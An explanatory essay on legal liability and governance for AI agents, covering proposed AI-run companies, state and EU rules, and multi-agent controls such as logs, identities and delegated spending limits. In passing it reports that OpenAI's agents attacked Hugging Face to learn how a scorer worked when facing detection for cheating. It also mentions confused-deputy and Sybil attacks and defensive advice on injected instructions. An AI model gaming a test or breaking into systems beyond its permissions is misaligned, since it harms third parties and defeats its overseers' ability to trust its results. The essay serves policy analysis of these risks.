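Arbel and colleagues reply that existing law limits this kind of abuse. Courts can make owners pay personally if they gave a company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used the company to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongs they had ordered, and people who carelessly created a harmful AI system could not use the A-corp as a defence. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

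These rules would help against an owner who set up an empty A-corp on purpose. They would help less if the A-corp had a reasonable amount of money and then caused an unusually large loss. Lawmakers could require A-corps to carry insurance, as they do for drivers, but they could require the same of anyone who deploys an agent. Victims would then be paid without making the agent a legal person.

Hoel and Aguirre also fear that giving AI agents even limited legal rights, such as the right to run a company without humans, would lead to more rights and eventually leave humans with less power. They want human control of AI systems, registration, and decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use AI to avoid liability. Arbel and colleagues think an agent's need for resources gives the law power over it. But an A-corp that became rich would be harder to restrain, for the same reason that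 rich companies are.

### Would software respond to a penalty?

Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties can influence an AI agent even though it doesn't fear prison or enjoy being rich. They point out that agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, and that a fine also makes a goal harder to reach. They have put a simulation online so that sceptics can see language models respond to changes in legal penalties.

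An agent can respond to a penalty described in a simulation more easily than it can consider a possible lawsuit in the middle of a long task. Penalties can also give an agent a reason to hide what it did, as well as a reason to behave. OpenAI's agents responded to the prospect of being caught cheating by attacking Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

Arbel and colleagues say that AI agents pursue goals of their own, which differ from those of their developers and users. The philosopher Nicholas Shea disagrees. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he argues that today's AI agents, unlike living things, act for purposes imposed from outside, though this could change.

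Shea's view doesn't rule out fining an A-corp, because a system can respond to incentives wherever its purposes come from. But the view does make blame less appropriate. A dog can learn not to steal food if its owner scolds it, but we don't think the dog is guilty of theft. If an agent's purposes come from people, those people are also the natural ones to ask for an explanation.

### Companies are already legal persons

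An AI agent can already work inside an ordinary company, which can pay damages and appear in court. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna hires staff, chooses the stock and sets prices. A customer with a complaint can sue the business, so Luna doesn't need to be a legal person.

Legal scholars disagree about letting software run legal entities. Arbel and colleagues cite Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing business law already allows it, and Lynn LoPucki, who would ban such entities because they would be useful mainly to criminals. Unlike many existing companies, A-corps would have to disclose their owners. That is an advantage, but lawmakers could require the same of ordinary companies.

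Other lawyers would keep liability with existing legal persons. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They think liability must ultimately rest on humans or on legal persons such as companies. In Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues against AI responsibility because AI currently lacks legal personality, which a legislature could change.

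An A-corp would have added little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was easy to identify and could pay. In the heating example, a register would have helped the neighbour find the three companies, but the neighbour would still have had to show that they were at fault. The case for giving an agent assets is strongest when no owner can be found, but even then somebody has to set the money aside before the owner disappears.

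### What the law allows now

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Idaho passed its ban in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These bans may not stop an AI agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person, not the agent.

Delaware may go in the other direction. Its draft law would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, but would at first operate only in state-supervised tests. The choice matters beyond Delaware because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there. Quinn reports that the draft would also exempt from the state's freedom of information law many of the records these companies give regulators. That could make it harder for victims and researchers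 to learn what went wrong.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the governor on 26 October to ask for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah | Bans on legal personhood for AI | Passed in 2022 and 2024 |
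| Wyoming and Tennessee | Legal recognition for organisations that software helps to govern | Passed |
| Delaware | Companies with an AI agent as legal manager | Draft, not introduced by 19 November 2026 |
| Argentina | Legal status for companies run by AI | Under consideration in October 2026 |
| European Union | "Electronic persons" that could be liable for damage | Suggested by the European Parliament in 2017, never adopted |

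## Which rules would a group of agents need that a single tool does not?

If an AI agent ran its own company, victims could sue the company, but they would still need to find out which agent caused the harm, and somebody would have to stop that agent. Both tasks require controls such as logs, permissions and human checks. With an AI tool, the user does much of the checking by reading each answer before acting on it. Once agents pass work to each other, other people or systems have to do that checking, and the company that deployed the first agent may not control them.

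Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers, according to the rules that all the agents in a group share:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations govern their own agents under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** agents interact with nobody governing the whole.

A company's tier depends on where it runs its agents, not on how capable they are. A simple agent that answers strangers is in an open environment, but a very capable one that deals only with its owner's other agents is not.

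Reid and colleagues then ask what happens at each tier to four practices:

- **Attribution:** establishing which agents caused an outcome and who answers for them
- **Authorisation:** making sure each agent acts within what its principal has allowed
- **Oversight:** letting people see what agents are doing, understand it and step in
- **Evaluation:** testing whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and after launch

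A single agent also needs all four rules, but each is harder to apply to a group. The evidence of what went wrong may be spread across several agents' records, agents can give permissions to other agents, people have more activity to watch, and agents that passed their tests individually may fail when they work together.

### One insurance claim, three tiers

Reid and colleagues mention claims processing at every tier. Suppose a storm damages a roof, and the owner claims $1,800 from an insurer.

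At first the insurer runs the whole process with three agents of its own. One reads the documents, another checks the policy and the last makes the payment. The reading agent misreads $1,800 as $18,000, and the insurer pays ten times too much. If the insurer gave each agent its own identity and logged every hand-off, it can see where the mistake began. It can also make the payment agent confirm that someone has properly approved a payment. Without that check, an agent with no power to pay could get the payment agent to pay for it, a problem known as the confused deputy.

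The insurer can take three steps without anyone else's agreement. It can limit how many claims each human reviewer handles, add known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch, and test the three agents together by feeding them corrupted files and delayed replies.

Now suppose the insurer joins a network of roofers, whose agents quote for repairs and accept jobs under shared rules. Each roofer keeps its own logs, so the insurer can't investigate a strange quote beyond its own side of the conversation. The network has to provide identities that every member can check and a way to combine members' logs. The insurer also can no longer count on undoing its agent's mistakes, because a roofer may already have ordered the tiles. A cancellation period would help, but only the network can impose one on all its members.

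The insurer can still watch its own agents, but it can't see whether someone is claiming for the same roof from three insurers. The members have to combine information to spot that. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks in the Swift payment-messaging network improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. Testing also requires cooperation, because without joint tests the insurer can only build imitations of the roofers' agents, which may behave quite differently from the real ones.

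Finally, suppose the homeowner's personal agent finds a roofer's agent on the open internet, gets a quote and submits the claim. Neither agent's owner has agreed to the network's rules. The insurer can't make the owners keep logs or take part in tests, and it may not know who they are. Three similar quotes could come from three roofers or from one agent using three names (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

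The insurer still controls what its own agents can do. It can let an agent extract information from the claim but not pay it, and make the agent treat instructions in the documents as text rather than commands. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* similarly advises Australian organisations to assume that a stranger's agent might attack or manipulate theirs, and to limit what their own agent can access. The insurer could instead give its agent more freedom and deal only with agents that follow voluntary standards, but Reid and colleagues think the infrastructure for this is largely immature. Refusing to deal with agents at all may not work either, because a homeowner's agent can fill in the form meant for people.

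### What current rules cover

**The EU AI Act** is binding, and most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. It divides duties mainly between providers, who develop AI systems or put their names on them, and deployers, who use them professionally. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

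Under the Act's original timetable, most of these high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under either timetable, the duties apply to each system individually and include no separate rules for agents or groups of agents.

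The roof claim would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. The homeowner would not count as a deployer, because the Act exempts personal use. For systems that are high-risk, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and most suppliers of the system's components, but this requirement is hard to apply when an agent picks a partner during the job.

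**Singapore's government** launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. After feedback from more than 60 companies, the current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) added a discussion of risks from groups of agents, such as conflicting goals. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying whether these risks differ in kind from those of single agents. Most of the framework's recommendations concern an organisation's own agents and its contracts with suppliers.

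**The Five Eyes guidance** is also advice. Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For groups of agents, it recommends a unified log of their exchanges and a register used to exclude unknown agents. These controls work best when one organisation can configure the whole system.

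The **AI Agent Standards Initiative**, which the US standards agency NIST announced in February 2026, deals more directly with agents that cross company boundaries. According to Srinivasan, agent identity is a main research priority, and NIST has published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

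US law on agents could become more specific. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill covering agents that serve consumers. The bill would require that users can limit and withdraw an agent's authority and that the agent keeps records of its actions. NIST would identify standards for how agents deal with online platforms.

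| Measure | Is it binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with duties starting at different times | Single systems and general-purpose models |
| Singapore's framework | No | Agents, with some advice on groups |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Agents and groups, mostly within one organisation |
| NIST's initiative | No | Standards for agents, including their identity |
| AI AGENT Act | Not unless Congress passes it | Consumers' agents and their dealings with platforms |

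### A record of every hand-off

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record each time one agent passes work to another. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. If the insurer overpaid a roofer, the record would show whether the roofer's agent had asked for $18,000 or the insurer's agent had misread the quote. But if no single agent made a decisive mistake, even a perfect record can only identify the agents involved.

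A company can require these records from its own agents, and a network can make them a condition of membership. Requiring them from agents that share neither a company nor a network would probably take a law. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its records digitally, which would let others detect later changes but wouldn't prove that the records are true.

Storing full messages in the shared log would pose a serious privacy risk, because a claim that passes through five agents could leave five copies of the homeowner's address and bank details. The log could instead hold a digital fingerprint of each message, while the companies kept the messages. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered a message, but it couldn't be used to recover the message if every copy were lost.

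Shared logs could also weaken competition. If roofers could read each other's quotes, they might find it easier to keep prices high, much as the US government alleged landlords did using RealPage's pooled data. An independent body could hold the log and release entries only after an incident.

If a company in the middle of a chain refuses to keep records, its neighbours' records can still show what it received and passed on, unless only that company knew who came next. Voluntary record keeping would therefore leave many gaps. If 80% of companies kept records, only about 41% of random four-company chains would have a complete record.

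### An identity tied to a legal person

A record is much less useful if nobody can tell who is behind the agent it names. Reid and colleagues describe how a company can lose track even of its own agents, because several may share one login, or one may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing. Existing technology can fix this inside a company. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Someone then has to make sure that any supervising agent can also be traced to a person or company.

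Agents that are strangers to one another need identities from an issuer they all trust. Reid and colleagues compare such an issuer to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that gives websites free security certificates. No equivalent exists for agents. A government could fund one and require businesses to register their agents, and marketplaces could admit only registered agents.

If a homeowner's agent used the same identity everywhere, companies could link the owner's insurance claims to their shopping and medical appointments. A registrar could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier for each service and revealing the owner only when a court orders it. A large AI company that issued identities could reduce competition by making it hard for customers to switch to a rival. Reid and colleagues also note that commercial platforms have no incentive to issue identities to agents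 that people run on their own computers.

If an agent's owner refuses to register it, other companies can refuse to deal with it. This can block purchases, which need a seller's cooperation, but not break-ins like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face. An unregistered agent might also avoid being refused by posing as a person.

Cancelling an agent's identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Identities that expire quickly avoid this problem but do not suit agents that run for months.

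### Limits on passed authority

In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers instead of $10,000. Someone corrects the limit while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing the company to the purchase.

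When an agent passes on work, it should pass on only the authority the next agent needs. IMDA recommends that authority generally be non-transferable and last for a limited time, and that people not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

A group of agents needs limits on the group as a whole, not only on each agent. If an orchestrating agent with a $5,000 budget starts ten agents and gives each a $5,000 limit, they could spend $50,000 between them. To prevent this, the payment system has to count all their spending against the original $5,000 budget.

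A deployer can do most of this through its own payment and login systems, so the limits still work when another company refuses to cooperate. The insurer's bank can reject an oversized payment whatever the roofer's agent has agreed to, though the insurer may still have to argue about whether it owes the money. But the deployer can't control what another company's agent does with information it already has, or whether that agent hands the job to someone else.

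This measure poses little risk to privacy and may improve it, since agents with narrower jobs need less personal data. The risk to competition is also fairly small, but a marketplace could set tighter limits for rivals' agents than for its own.

### Default liability

Srinivasan proposes a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible. A legislature could impose this presumption on companies that have no contract with one another. The rule would not directly require anyone to share personal data, but developers would probably keep more detailed logs to defend themselves.

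The harm to competition could be larger. A big developer can absorb a few expensive claims, any one of which might put a start-up out of business. Developers might also let their agents work only with a short list of approved partners, which would make it harder for new companies to find customers. Some companies already restrict agents for safety. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD confines agents from outside software suppliers to those suppliers' own systems by default, because the agents may not have been fully tested across several platforms.

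Of these four measures, only default liability clearly helps a victim when the other companies in the chain keep no records and can't be identified, as long as the orchestrating agent's developer can be found and can pay. But it is hard to apply when no agent is clearly in charge. For example, the homeowner's agent and the insurer's agent might both give instructions to the roofer's agent, and each developer could claim that the other's agent was in charge.

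### How much of this is new?

Companies already apply many of these measures to their staff and suppliers. They give employees only the access they need, keep audit trails, name someone responsible for each process and check their suppliers. Reid and colleagues say that organisations can extend such practices to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline.

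This view fits hand-off logs, agent identities and spending limits well when one company runs all the agents. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses a system that a manager could also use for a new employee. It sorts internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The company's agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not touch the remaining 10%.

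Other controls need more adaptation. Companies often require two people to approve a large payment because one may notice what the other misses. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. But agents may all miss the same problem or, as at Hugging Face, treat one another's messages as permission. An ordinary program that checks the payment against fixed rules would often be a better second approver than another agent.

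A company can't create joint tests, a trusted issuer of identities or monitoring across many companies by improving its own procedures. Other industries have built such shared controls. Aviation has international rules, and stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. An exchange can do this because its members have accepted its rules, but agents on the open internet have no comparable body. Reid and colleagues think it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if, to contain a failure, it halted activity across the companies that depend on a shared system.
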